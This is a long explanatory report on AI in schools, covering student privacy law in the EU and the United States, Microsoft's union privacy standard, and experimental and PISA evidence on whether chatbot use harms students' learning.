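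None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations in the member states. The European Commission also missed its February 2, 2026 deadline for explaining which systems count as high-risk, and the guidelines it published on May 19 were only a draft, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026).

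The amendment could help disabled students by allowing more developers, as well as organizations that use AI, to process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. For example, the maker of a reading app could check whether its speech recognition fails children with speech disorders, which it can't do without knowing which children have them.

The EU AI Act's ban on inferring students' emotions has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, it covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. A school may not use a webcam program that rates how bored a student looks, but the ban does not stop a chatbot from inferring from a student's typed messages that she is anxious.

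The ban has exceptions for medical and safety reasons, but the Commission reads them strictly. Therapeutic uses qualify only if the product is a certified medical device, and monitoring students' general well-being doesn't qualify. This could affect robots for autistic students that track facial expressions with a camera. The ban doesn't cover a robot that only detects a smile, but one that infers that the student is happy may need medical certification before a school can use it.

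### Student records and children's privacy in the United States

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR. The main law on student records, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), dates from 1974 and applies to schools that receive federal money. It lets parents see their child's records and ask for corrections, and schools generally need parents' written consent before disclosing a record that identifies the child.

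Schools can share records with software companies under an exception for outsiders who do work that school staff would otherwise do. The school must keep direct control over how the company uses the records, and the company may not use them for anything else. When a teacher uploads essays to a chatbot on her own initiative, the school has no such control. Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, reports that Anthropic launched a version of its chatbot Claude for teachers and promised to align it with FERPA. In August 2026, the company clarified that teachers who upload student work might still break the law unless their district approves.

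FERPA imposes duties on schools, while the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) regulates companies whose websites or apps are directed to children under 13, or that knowingly collect such children's data. These companies must notify parents, get their verifiable consent and delete a child's data on request. They may not require more data than an activity reasonably needs. The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) updated the detailed requirements, and companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of the changes.

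The updated rule also covers biometric identifiers, which matters for apps that listen to children read. Companies now need parents' consent before they use children's data for targeted advertising or disclose it to third parties, according to K-12 Dive. In the notice explaining the rule, the commission said that disclosing a child's data to train AI is not integral to a service and so needs separate consent.

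A school district may consent in place of the parents if the company uses the data only for education and not commercially. The commission had planned to write this exception into the rule, but put it off because the Education Department intended to change the FERPA regulations. Schools therefore still rely on the commission's older guidance. COPPA covers only children under 13, so it protects Nora's classmates who are still 12 but not Nora.

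State laws fill some of the gaps. Most states have passed student privacy laws since 2013, and California's law bars companies that run school software from selling student data or using it for targeted advertising.

### What may a school do with a free chatbot account?

The table shows the usual legal position when a teacher or student accepts a chatbot's consumer terms and the school has no contract with the company. National and state rules can change that position.

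| What the school wants to do | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for three versions of a worksheet, with no student details | Yes | Yes |
| Paste in a student's essay without the name | Only if nobody could identify the student from the text | Only if the text doesn't identify the student, or the district has approved the tool |
| Upload a support plan or a diagnosis | No | No, unless the parents consent in writing |
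| Tell 11-year-olds to open accounts | No | No, unless parents consent or the company limits itself to educational use |
| Show the class how a chatbot works from the teacher's account | Yes, without personal data | Yes, without personal data |

A teacher can usually get useful help within these limits. The prompt "Rewrite this text for a 13-year-old who reads slowly" describes thousands of students. Telling the AI that the student is Nora, who has dyslexia and whose parents are separating, would expose her without improving the text.

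Turning 13 does not make a free account suitable for compulsory schoolwork. EU countries set the age at which children can consent to online services on their own between 13 and 16, and many companies require a parent's permission for users under 18. A student also can't freely consent if refusing means missing the lesson. What Nora types at home on her own initiative is between her family and the company. FERPA does not protect it, because it is not a school record.

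### Technical safeguards and their limits

**Collecting less** data is the most dependable safeguard, because hackers can't steal data that a company doesn't have. Deleting data early helps for the same reason. Suppose a platform serves one million students at a time, and each year 100,000 leave and are replaced. After ten years, a company that deletes nothing holds records on two million people. If it deletes records 180 days after a student leaves, it holds about 1.05 million, so a theft exposes roughly half as many people. Pennsylvania's official guidance, *Rigorous Evaluation of AI Tools*, advises districts to let AI companies keep only the minimum data needed for the service. Companies have a reason to interpret "needed" broadly, since they also want data for developing products.

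Running the model on the device, as the reading app KOBI does with speech recognition, keeps raw data off companies' servers. This only partly protects privacy if the app still sends scores to a teacher's dashboard, or if several children share a tablet. The small models that run on devices also tutor less well than large online ones, so a school may have to accept worse teaching for better privacy.

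Removing names often leaves a student identifiable, even when no single document is enough to identify the student. In a hypothetical example from Sparks, one teacher uploads notes on reading support for students with a type of dyslexia. A student's essay about a family fight on vacation in Maine shows signs of the same disability. Another teacher asks for help with a letter to a child whose parents decided to divorce right after a trip to Maine. An AI system with access to all three could connect them to one child. Studies have found that current models can often identify people in data without names by combining such facts with writing style, although none has tested this on student data.

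A contract that forbids training AI models on student data keeps a student's sentences from turning up in a later model's answers. But a school can't see what a company does on its servers, so it has to rely on audits or whistleblowers to detect violations. The wording also matters, because a company may promise not to train models on student data while keeping the right to use it to "improve products."

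### Do authorities enforce the law?

European authorities have acted against schools and technology companies, but often slowly. In 2019 Sweden's data protection authority fined the municipality of Skellefteå about €20,000 because a school used facial recognition to take attendance in a class of 22 students. The families had agreed, but the authority held that their consent was invalid because students depend on the school. In Denmark, one father's complaint in 2019 led the data protection authority to order 53 municipalities in January 2024 to stop passing student data to Google for purposes such as developing its products.

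The US Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that families can't sue under FERPA. The Education Department can withdraw federal money from a school that breaks the law, but it has never done so. The penalty would mostly hurt students, so the threat isn't very credible.

The Federal Trade Commission can act directly against companies. In December 2025 it announced an order against Illuminate Education. Four years earlier, a hacker had used a former employee's login to copy the company's records on more than 10 million students. The order requires the company to delete data it doesn't need and improve its security, which may protect future students but can't retrieve the stolen records. A commissioner said in March 2026 that the agency was "willing and eager" to enforce the updated children's privacy rule, according to Davis Polk's *FTC prioritizes COPPA enforcement*. It is too early to tell whether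 the agency will enforce the rule in schools.

### Microsoft's contract with the teachers' union

In September 2026 Microsoft became the first large AI company to accept a privacy standard for schools written by the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the second-largest teachers' union in the United States. The standard is the *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) of the National Academy for AI Instruction, which trains teachers. The academy grew out of a $23 million partnership between the union and Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the union was negotiating with one of its own partners.

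The standard is stricter than most companies' ordinary terms, but many of its promises have conditions.

| Promise | Condition or limit |
|---|---|
| No training of AI models on student or teacher data, even without names | The company may use the data to improve safety features, such as detection of self-harm or grooming |
| No use of student data for product development | The company may use nameless technical data to improve its products |
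| No behavioral tracking, keystroke logging or biometric data | A district can approve exceptions in writing |
| Deletion when a district asks for it | Within 180 days, or later if the law requires the company to keep the data |
| Notice of a data breach within 72 hours | The clock starts when the company learns of the breach |
| No features that simulate friendship or foster emotional dependency | Covers only products designed mainly for education |

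The limit in the last row applies to the whole standard. It excludes general-purpose products for office work or search, even when a school licenses them. A district would have to find out which of Microsoft's AI features count as educational before relying on these protections.

The publicity leaves out some of these conditions. In its press release, the AFT says the agreement ensures that "students can never be tracked," although a district can approve tracking. Microsoft's fact sheet, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, says that AI use stops if the company doesn't fix violations. But under the agreement, the union can't expel a company for unfinished fixes while the company is working on them diligently.

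Still, the standard gives districts a contract they can enforce against the company, which FERPA does not. Since November 1, any US district has been able to add the terms to its agreement with Microsoft without renegotiating the rest. A district can then end the agreement over a serious violation that Microsoft fails to fix, and can seek damages. Microsoft must also pay for an independent study of how its AI products work for different groups of students, including those with disabilities, and may not influence the results.

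Few of the country's roughly 13,000 districts have used the offer so far. In its first weeks, about two dozen expressed interest, a Microsoft executive told Keierleber, in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*. Anthropic has since also adopted the standard. OpenAI was still negotiating in September, and Google, the largest supplier of technology to American schools, had not said whether it would offer similar protections, according to Gecker (2026), in *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students*. A contract protects a district only if the district can refuse the supplier's terms. In December, 39 Democrats in Washington asked regulators to investigate Google, which had told districts that they would lose its search engine if they opted out of its AI features.

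Another objection is that the standard does not address AI's effects on children's learning and well-being. Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigns against AI in schools, called it "a giant nothingburger" for this reason. In *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft* (2026), Josh Golin, director of the child advocacy group Fairplay, welcomes the limits on data but fears that schools will take them as proof that the products are safe and effective. He wants a five-year pause on generative AI in schools. His claim that there is "no evidence" that AI products teach children effectively is too strong, since the British trials of LearnLM and Medly found gains, though only over short periods. But he is right that a privacy contract is not evidence that a tool teaches well.

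Golin also argues that regulators should enforce such rules because schools can't. A survey published in December 2026 by ISC Research, which studies international schools, supports him. According to Prospectus' *Only 7 per cent of international schools have a formal AI risk*, the survey covered 241 school leaders in 64 countries. Half of their schools had officially adopted Google Gemini, but only 7% had a formal AI risk assessment and 2% kept a register of how they used AI. In 63% of the schools, the governing body had little or no involvement in AI strategy.

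The answers are self-reported, and international schools, most of which charge fees, may differ from state schools. Some schools may also have checked their AI tools as part of an ordinary data protection assessment, so the 7% doesn't mean the others broke the law. The missing registers are harder to excuse, because a school that has no list of its AI tools can't tell which companies to ask to delete a student's data when she leaves.

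## Does using AI weaken students' thinking?

Many parents and teachers fear that students will learn less because a chatbot can do the thinking that schoolwork is supposed to make them do. This fear mixes three claims. Experiments support fairly well the claim that students learn less from a task when AI supplies the answers. The evidence that regular users lose skills they already had is thin. The broadest claim is that AI makes young people worse at thinking in general, and almost none of the evidence for it separates AI from other causes.

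### How good work can hide weak knowledge

People learn mostly by doing something difficult with new material, such as recalling it, applying it or finding out why an answer was wrong. Suppose a class has to explain for homework why ice floats. One student writes that ice is light, remembers that an iceberg weighs far more than a glass of water, and after some trouble arrives at density. Another copies a good paragraph about density from a chatbot and gets a better mark. On a test a week later, both have to say whether a piece of candle will float in melted wax, given that solid wax is denser than liquid wax. The first student can probably work out that it sinks, while the second may remember only that frozen things float.

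Copying a paragraph from AI also hides the signs that a student hasn't understood the material. A student who gets stuck knows she has to go back to the chapter, and a teacher who reads 25 confused answers knows the class needs another lesson. When copied answers make the homework look good, neither sees the problem. This is why researchers worry as much about the loss of metacognition, the planning and checking of one's own thinking, as about the lost practice.

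Cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to a tool, isn't always harmful. People have written things down instead of memorizing them for thousands of years. As in Nora's history lesson, the harm depends on whether the student hands over the part of the work that the lesson is meant to teach.

### The trial in Türkiye

The Outlook's main evidence of harm comes from a large high school in Türkiye. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes a randomized trial there in fall 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11, across about 50 mathematics classes. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the semester's curriculum.

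Every session began with a teacher reviewing a topic and solving examples on the board. Students then worked through practice problems and took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. The groups differed only in what they could use during practice. Some classes had just their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, a plain GPT-4 chatbot that received the practice problem and an instruction to act as a tutor. A third set of classes had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but also received the correct solution, the teachers' notes on common mistakes and an instruction to give hints without revealing the answer.

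| Help during practice | Practice score out of 100 | Exam score out of 100, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28 | 32 |
| Plain chatbot | 42 (48% higher) | 27 (17% lower) |
| Tutor version | 65 (127% higher) | 32 (no significant difference) |

The plain chatbot therefore raised practice scores and lowered exam scores, while the tutor version raised practice scores much more and left exam scores roughly unchanged. The OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, blurs this difference in the Outlook's editorial. He gives both practice gains and then writes that "students performed 17% worse once access was removed," as if this applied to both groups, but it applies only to the students with the plain chatbot. The researchers have since made the distinction clearer by retitling the paper, which appeared in a leading journal in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm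 Learning*.

The 17% loss sounds larger than it was because scores were low in all groups. Seventeen percent of 32 is about 5 points out of 100, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 10 points. That is 0.2 standard deviations, on the border between small and medium by the OECD's convention. For the tutor version, the interval runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 2, which all but rules out a large effect in either direction. The tutor version had no detectable harm or lasting benefit, even though students did much better during practice. Other AI tutors have raised test scores in the trials described earlier.

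The students misjudged how AI had affected them. Those with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those with the tutor version thought they had done significantly better. AI narrowed the spread of scores during practice by helping the weakest students most, but the spread in the exam was no smaller than without AI.

Bastani and colleagues considered two explanations for the lower exam scores. The chatbot may have misled students, since GPT-4 made many mistakes in mathematics at the time. When the researchers gave it each of the 57 practice problems ten times, only 51% of its answers were right. Students may also have used it as a "crutch" and skipped the thinking, since their most common message was "What is the answer?"

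Each exam problem had a matching practice problem, so the researchers could compare these explanations. If GPT-4's wrong answers were to blame, students should have done worst on exam problems whose practice versions it usually got wrong. Its errors cost students a lot of points during practice but made much less difference in the exam, where the effect of reasoning errors, by far the most common kind, was too small to distinguish from zero. These results fit the crutch explanation better.

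The trial is famous, but it has limits that people tend to overlook. It took place in one school, and students took the exam in the same session as the practice, so it measured what they had learned in the past hour, not what they knew a month later. Practice scores counted toward students' grades, so they had a good reason to ask the chatbot for answers. They might have used the chatbot differently if only the exam had counted, but much real homework is graded too.

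### Two studies of essay writing

Writing is harder to study than mathematics because an essay has no single right answer to check. Fan and colleagues (2025) popularized the term "metacognitive laziness" in *Beware of metacognitive laziness*. They had 117 university students write an essay and then revise it, randomly assigning each student to revise with ChatGPT, a human expert, writing-analysis tools or no extra help.

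The ChatGPT group's essays improved most, but the four groups did not differ significantly on tests of what they had learned about the topic and whether they could apply it elsewhere. The groups were equally motivated but worked differently. Records of their activity showed that students with ChatGPT tended to go back and forth between the chatbot and their text, and spent less effort on rereading the sources and evaluating their own work.

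The study supports the idea that better work doesn't mean more learning, but it doesn't show that students learned less with ChatGPT. With about 30 students in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate loss or gain in learning. "Laziness" is also an interpretation. A student who stops rereading because the chatbot has already pointed out the weak paragraph may just be efficient, and one session is too short to show a habit.

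Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), at the MIT Media Lab, got far more publicity for *Your Brain on ChatGPT* because they measured brain activity. They had 54 adults from Boston-area universities write short essays while wearing caps that record electrical signals from the scalp. One group of 18 used ChatGPT, another used a search engine and the third used no tools. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just finished, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. The ChatGPT users also had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely signals from different parts of the brain move together.

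The memory result is striking but unsurprising, since people remember sentences they composed better than sentences they pasted. The brain recordings show that the ChatGPT users were doing less mental work while they wrote. They do not show brain damage, and the researchers asked journalists not to use words such as "brain rot."

Their larger claim is that ChatGPT users build up a "cognitive debt" that remains when they write alone. It depends on a fourth session, for which only 18 people returned. In that session, the ChatGPT users wrote unaided and the unaided writers used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users had weaker brain connectivity than the unaided writers had reached in their earlier sessions. Vitomir Kovanović and Rebecca Marrone, who study learning at the University of South Australia, pointed out in 2025 that this comparison is unfair, because the unaided writers had had three sessions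 to get used to writing without ChatGPT and the former ChatGPT users had had only one. In a published comment on the study, Stankovic and colleagues also questioned the sample size, the analysis of the brain signals and inconsistencies in the reported results. The study's evidence is too weak to guide school policy, though it justifies a larger experiment.

### Do results from 2023 carry over to newer models?

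GPT-4 is very old by AI standards, and today's chatbots rarely get school mathematics wrong. If GPT-4's mistakes had caused the losses in Türkiye, the result would now be mainly of historical interest. But if the losses came from students using it as a crutch, the result still matters, because a careful student has much less reason to check the work of a reliable chatbot than of one that is wrong half the time.

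The data from Türkiye can't settle this. In a separate analysis, Bastani and colleagues estimated the plain chatbot's effect at different error rates. On problems that GPT-4 always solved, the chatbot raised practice scores by about 36 points out of 100, as much as the tutor version did. A modern chatbot would therefore probably make homework look much better than the 48% figure suggests. The estimated loss in the exam on such problems was 3.5 points, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no loss.

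Newer experiments fill part of this gap. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first two, American adults recruited online solved fraction problems like (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Half had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers gave the model the correct solution to every problem, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the right answer. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone had to solve three more problems alone.

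In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of these last problems and the comparison group 74%. Part of this gap probably came from how the researchers excluded participants. They had removed people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, to screen out those who couldn't do fractions. But people with GPT-5 could solve three without knowing any fractions, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. Liu and colleagues recognized the problem and repeated the experiment with 667 new people, using a short test before anyone had AI to decide whom to exclude. The gap shrank to 6 percentage points, with 71% solved in the AI group and 77% in the other.

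The loss was 0.2 standard deviations, about the same as in Türkiye. The similarity is partly luck, since the participants and tasks were so different, but it suggests that the harm remained when the answers were reliable. In the researchers' third experiment, unaided results in reading comprehension were also worse.

How people used the chatbot seems to have mattered more than whether they had access to it. The table shows results from the second experiment, with the AI group divided by what participants said they had mainly done.

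| Group | Problems solved without AI | Problems skipped |
|---|---|---|
| No AI available | 77% | 7% |
| AI available, mainly asked for answers | 65% | 13% |
| AI available, mainly asked for hints or explanations | 76% | 5% |
| AI available, not used | 89% | 7% |

About six in ten participants with AI mainly asked it for answers, and this group accounts for the whole loss. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the table can't show that asking for hints is safe. People who ask for hints may be more interested in mathematics to begin with. The groups had done about equally well on the short test beforehand, which makes that explanation less likely, but the test had only three easy problems.

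Liu and colleagues interpret the skipped problems as a loss of persistence. In the first experiment, the AI group skipped 20% of the final problems and the comparison group skipped 11%. In the second, better-controlled experiment, the rates were 10% and 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants received the same payment whatever they did, and some may have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing a convenient tool, not because they were less able to persist. A 13-year-old with a grade at stake might also react differently from a paid adult.

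A much larger study, published in June 2026, looked at the ordinary schoolwork of 27,000 Chinese students. According to the Bloomberg report in The Star, it found that AI reduced the time they spent on homework and raised their homework scores, but led to significantly worse exam results. This is the same pattern as in Türkiye.

The model's version may not matter much. The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* finds no significant difference in effects between studies that used ChatGPT-3.5 and studies that used ChatGPT-4, perhaps because most course tasks were easy enough for the older model. But both models are now out of date, and comparing separate studies gives much weaker evidence than a trial that tests two models side by side. The effects found in 2023 may differ in size with a new model, but the basic result probably still holds, because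 it depends on what the student stops doing.

### What PISA 2025 found

PISA can't measure learning from a single task, but it covers far more students than any experiment. In 2025 the OECD asked 15-year-olds for the first time how often they used AI chatbots for schoolwork. It asked about three specific tasks (summarizing a text they had to read, doing preliminary research on a new topic and drafting text for a written assignment) and one general purpose, "to help me learn," which was the most common use. According to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, 46% of students in OECD countries use AI at least weekly to help them learn, and just under one in five use it almost daily.

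Students who don't use AI for the three specific tasks score higher in science than those who do. The Star reports that students who never or almost never have AI draft their texts averaged 509, while those who do so almost every day averaged 481. These averages are adjusted for family background. The 28-point gap is the largest in the press coverage. *PISA 2025* (Schleicher, 2026) equates roughly 20 points with a year of learning, so the gap corresponds to almost a year and a half.

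That makes it easy to confuse Schleicher's 20 points, which measure progress in school, with a gap between users and non-users. Press reports that give a gap of about 20 points must be comparing groups other than students who never use AI for drafting and those who do so almost daily. Dozens of gaps are possible, because the data cover four purposes, several levels of frequency, and scores before and after adjustment, so a figure means little without knowing which groups it compares.

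Adjusting for students' background probably makes the gap larger, although such adjustments usually shrink differences between students. The OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, the chapter of the PISA results that covers AI, shows that non-users tend to come from poorer families and frequent users from richer ones. Students from richer families score higher on average, by 85 points in science between the top and bottom quarters. This raises the frequent users' average, so the gap before adjustment is probably smaller than 28 points.

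The results are less negative for some other kinds of use. The table gives the main comparisons in science, as averages across OECD countries.

| Use of AI | Who scores higher |
|---|---|
| Drafting texts | Students who never do it, by 28 points over almost daily users |
| Summarizing texts or preliminary research | Non-users come first, then moderate users, ahead of both rare and almost daily users |
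| "To help me learn" | Non-users and weekly users score about the same, ahead of both occasional and almost daily users |
| Almost daily use, with or without lessons in judging AI's answers | Students who regularly have such lessons, by 13 points |

Moderate users here are students who use AI between once a month and twice a week. The Star reports that weekly users of AI "to help me learn" outperform everyone else, including non-users. The OECD describes the two groups as similar after adjusting for background, which is the safer interpretation.

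The result for critical users, in the last row, needs the most caution. About six in ten students have had to assess the quality of AI-generated information in class. Among them, those who use AI for learning at least weekly do slightly better than those who use it rarely or never. This fits the idea that students can learn to use chatbots well. But students from poorer families are less likely to get such lessons, and after adjusting for student and school background, the OECD finds no average link between the lessons and science scores. The 13 points may therefore partly reflect which schools offer them. After the same adjustment, lessons in assessing online information in general are still linked to higher scores.

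### Why the gap does not show that AI lowers scores

Weaker students have more reason to ask a chatbot for help. Suppose AI has no effect on learning. Of 200 students from similar families, 100 are strong in science and average 540 points, and the other 100 are weak and average 440. If 10 of the strong students and 27 of the weak ones use AI every day, the daily users average 467 points and the others 495, a 28-point gap that AI did not cause.

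These numbers are invented but not extreme. In the example, 18.5% of students use AI daily, which is close to the real share. Adjusting for family background, as the OECD does, would not remove the gap, because the students in the example all come from similar families. Family background accounts for only 12% of the variation in science scores within countries, according to the OECD's *Executive Summary* of the PISA results. Two sisters can differ greatly in how easily they learn science, and it may be the one who finds it hard who asks a chatbot every evening.

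The OECD uses the same reasoning elsewhere in the chapter. Countries where more schools ban phones tend to have lower science scores. The OECD suggests that systems with low scores may have introduced bans as a remedy, so the correlation doesn't show that bans make students worse at science.

The results also fit poorly with simple harm from AI, because students who have a chatbot summarize a text every week score higher than those who do so once or twice a year. If each use did a little damage, the weekly users would score lower, and the rare users would score almost as well as non-users. Something else must distinguish these groups. Perhaps many rare users turn to AI only the night before a deadline, while some weekly users have a routine and a teacher who showed them how to use it.

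Selection could also hide some of the harm. Students who use AI almost every day report more curiosity than others, and curious students usually score higher. If daily users would otherwise have scored above average, AI may be lowering their scores by more than the gap shows. PISA tests each student only once, so the data can't show whether a student's score fell after she began using AI or was already low.

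The chapter warns that the results "do not necessarily imply a negative impact of AI use." The OECD's *PISA findings on artificial intelligence use, reading skills and learning* (2026), a short page introducing a video, omits this warning and says only that higher-performing students tend to be those who don't use AI. That is true, but most readers will take it as a causal claim. Hong (2026), in *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down*, goes further and writes that the OECD found AI "has led to" a drop in test scores, although he quotes the OECD's warning later.

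### Does the harm last, and does it spread?

An experiment in which students learn less from a lesson doesn't show that they lost anything they had before. The students in Türkiye who used the plain chatbot missed some practice in topics such as combinatorics, which they could make up later. If they used a chatbot this way for every assignment over several years, the missed practice could add up to a large gap in their knowledge. This is plausible, but nobody has yet followed students long enough to test it.

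Some evidence suggests that the shortfall lasts beyond the same day. Liu and colleagues cite a randomized trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had done coursework with AI still performed worse afterwards. These students, too, were learning the material for the first time.

The best-known evidence that people can lose an existing skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the colon. In examinations done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one such growth fell from about 28% before the clinics introduced AI to about 22% afterward. The study was not randomized, so something else, such as a change in the mix of patients, may have contributed to the drop. It is still more direct evidence about lost skills than anything from schools, because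 it compares the same kind of unaided work before and after people got used to AI. A 13-year-old who uses AI may never acquire a skill in the first place, which could be worse, but a test of lost skills would not detect it.

Evidence for a general decline in thinking is weaker still. Gerlich (2025) surveyed 666 people in Britain and found that heavier users of AI tools scored lower on measures of critical thinking. This correlation has the same problem as the PISA gap, since people who dislike hard thinking may be more drawn to a tool that does it for them.

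Falling test scores are weaker evidence than they first appear. The average reading score in OECD countries fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, and Schleicher reports large declines in students' ability to evaluate information and combine evidence from several sources, which they need to judge a chatbot's answer. The share of "hasty" readers, who answer quickly and wrongly, nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025, to 9%.

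The timing doesn't fit AI as the main cause. Reading scores peaked around 2012, a decade before ChatGPT, and about half of the 28-point fall had happened by 2022. Schleicher's list of likely causes includes more screen time, less reading for pleasure and changed attitudes to school since the pandemic, but not AI. Science scores have fallen by only 3 points since 2022, the period in which most students began to use chatbots. In Japan, far more students than average avoid AI for schoolwork, yet reading scores fell by 13 points after 2022, close to the OECD average of 14.

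AI may still have made the decline worse since 2022, or may do so in the future. Weak readers are less likely to notice when an AI's answer is incomplete or wrong. If they let a chatbot do their reading, they also get less practice, which could weaken their reading further. Each of these steps is plausible, but the PISA results can't show that this is happening.

Two weeks after the PISA results, the European Commission published *Friend or foe?* (2026), a research review that reaches a similar position. It concludes that the effect of generative AI depends on how students use it. In experiments, students who worked actively with its answers and added their own understanding learned more, while those who took the answers at face value could learn less. The review also finds that educational tools generally produce better results than general-purpose ones. It is more cautious about critical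 thinking, saying only that over-reliance "could" affect how students develop it.

The Commission goes too far when it adds that PISA 2025 has "confirmed" the importance of how students use AI. The OECD asked students how often they used chatbots and for what, but not whether they copied the answers or questioned them. A student who uses AI daily to draft her essays may question its output more than one who uses it weekly "to help me learn". The survey results are compatible with the experiments, but confirming the experiments' findings would take a study that observes what students do with the answers and then tests what they know.

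In its summary of the review, the European Commission calls for large, representative studies that follow students over time. Short experiments can't answer the questions that worry parents most, and even the trial in Türkiye gave each student only four sessions with AI. Longer studies could help answer them, although chatbots will change several times before the results arrive.

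## Can schools get the benefits while limiting the risks?

Schools have to decide what to do about AI well before those longer studies finish. On its web page for the Outlook, the OECD advises them to develop students' knowledge and skills "without GenAI, with educational GenAI, and then with general-purpose GenAI." It also wants developers to design tools with teachers, and teachers to monitor and guide what students do with them. Trials support some of this advice, but the order of the three stages and the case for monitoring are mostly based on judgment.

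### How much of the OECD's advice has evidence behind it?

The order of the stages has the least evidence behind it. The OECD gives no ages for the stages, so a school could spread them over a whole school career or a single week, with fractions on paper on Monday, a tutoring app on Wednesday and a chatbot on Friday. In the overview, Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal are less strict and would allow generative AI at any stage of education if the tool is well designed or the teacher has a sound purpose for it. The last session of the MIT essay study comes closest to testing the order, and the OECD concludes from it that "initial cognitive activation is crucial before using GenAI." That session was too small to be conclusive, but the order makes sense, because a student who has never added fractions can't tell whether a chatbot has added them correctly.

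The advice that teachers should design the task has better support. In the Nigerian trial, teachers supplied the prompts and the students learned more. The OECD also cites a computer science course that Kosar and colleagues redesigned so that a chatbot could not simply do the homework. Students had to defend their code orally in lab sessions and take the midterm exam on paper. Groups with and without access to AI had similar results. This suggests that good assignments can prevent the harm, though it doesn't show that AI helped anyone learn.

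Most of the evidence on designing tools with teachers concerns the teachers themselves. Ten mathematics teachers helped develop a tool for writing online lesson content. The tool halved their perceived workload and cut the time needed from months to hours. JeepyTA, the teaching assistant from chapter 9, lets instructors approve, edit or discard an answer before the student sees it. When students used its feedback to revise their essays, the share with top grades rose from about 64% to 95%. The OECD takes this as a sign of better revision, but the students had AI's help, and the OECD states in its first take-away that succeeding at a task with such help does not automatically lead to learning.

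The classroom chatbot in chapter 8 is at an earlier stage. Topali, Ortega-Arranz and Molenaar interviewed ten secondary school teachers and twelve students, discussed the results with a group of nine teachers, and then had eight teachers try a mock-up with fictional data. Teachers could give the chatbot their course documents and choose whether it offered hints or full answers. They could also set how often it gave made-up information, so that students would learn to check its answers.

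That last setting is a bad idea for students who are new to a topic, because they have no way to recognize an invented fact. A teacher who wants students to practice checking facts can hand out one AI-written page and tell the class that it contains three errors.

### When is AI help access, and when is it a shortcut?

Text-to-speech helped Nora study Pepys's diary, but in a reading test it would do the reading for her. Exam boards generally ask whether an aid replaces the skill the exam tests, and a teacher can ask the same about the skill a lesson teaches.

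The rule works only if the teacher can name the skill precisely. "Reading" covers both turning letters into words and understanding them, and text-to-speech replaces only the first. In England, exam rules let a student with reading difficulties use a computer reader, but not a human reader, in the part of the GCSE English Language exam that tests reading. A test of whether a seven-year-old can sound out words would have to exclude both.

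The table applies the rule to three common kinds of AI help.

| Help from AI | Acceptable when the lesson is about | Replaces the skill when the lesson is about |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing a text | Something else, and the text is only background | Finding the main point or judging a source |
| Correcting spelling | History, science or any subject where ideas count | Spelling, or writing in a foreign language |
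| Planning an essay | Writing clear paragraphs from a given plan | Building an argument and choosing the evidence |

Spelling is the easiest case because correcting a word doesn't change the idea it expresses. But if every subject excuses a student from spelling, she never practices it. The rule is right for each lesson, but over a year it works only if the school sets aside time for the skill.

Summarizing is a harder case than text-to-speech, which gives Nora every word of the diary. With a summary, she no longer chooses which words matter, and choosing them is often what the teacher wants her to practice. If the original is too long for her, she can listen to a shorter extract and still make that choice herself.

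Planning is hardest for students with ADHD, who may need help to start at all but also need to learn to plan. The help can shrink over time, which teachers call scaffolding. A chatbot might suggest three questions to answer for the first essay, then comment on the student's own plan for the second. By the fourth, the student would plan alone. This sequence follows ordinary teaching practice but is not a tested program.

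Even when AI supplies only ideas, it can make people's writing more alike. In a British experiment that the OECD cites, people wrote very short stories, some of them after getting up to five ideas from AI. Readers found the stories written with AI ideas more creative and better written, but those stories also resembled each other more.

The rule can also lead to different decisions for two students in the same class. For a classmate who reads well enough but dislikes it, the diary is reading practice as well as history, so the teacher can reasonably let Nora listen and ask him to read. A school that treats the software only as a shortcut will take it away from both students, but the classmate may avoid reading for years if the school considers only access.

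### Should teachers read students' chats?

Teachers in the chapter 8 study worried that they could not see how students used chatbots, and three of the twelve students admitted copying chatbot answers straight into their assignments. The mock-up therefore showed teachers every exchange between a student and the chatbot, along with the topics, the number of questions and alerts about possible copying. Seven of the eight teachers thought this would help them see where students were struggling, and five expected more control over AI in their lessons. Some teachers also expected more work.

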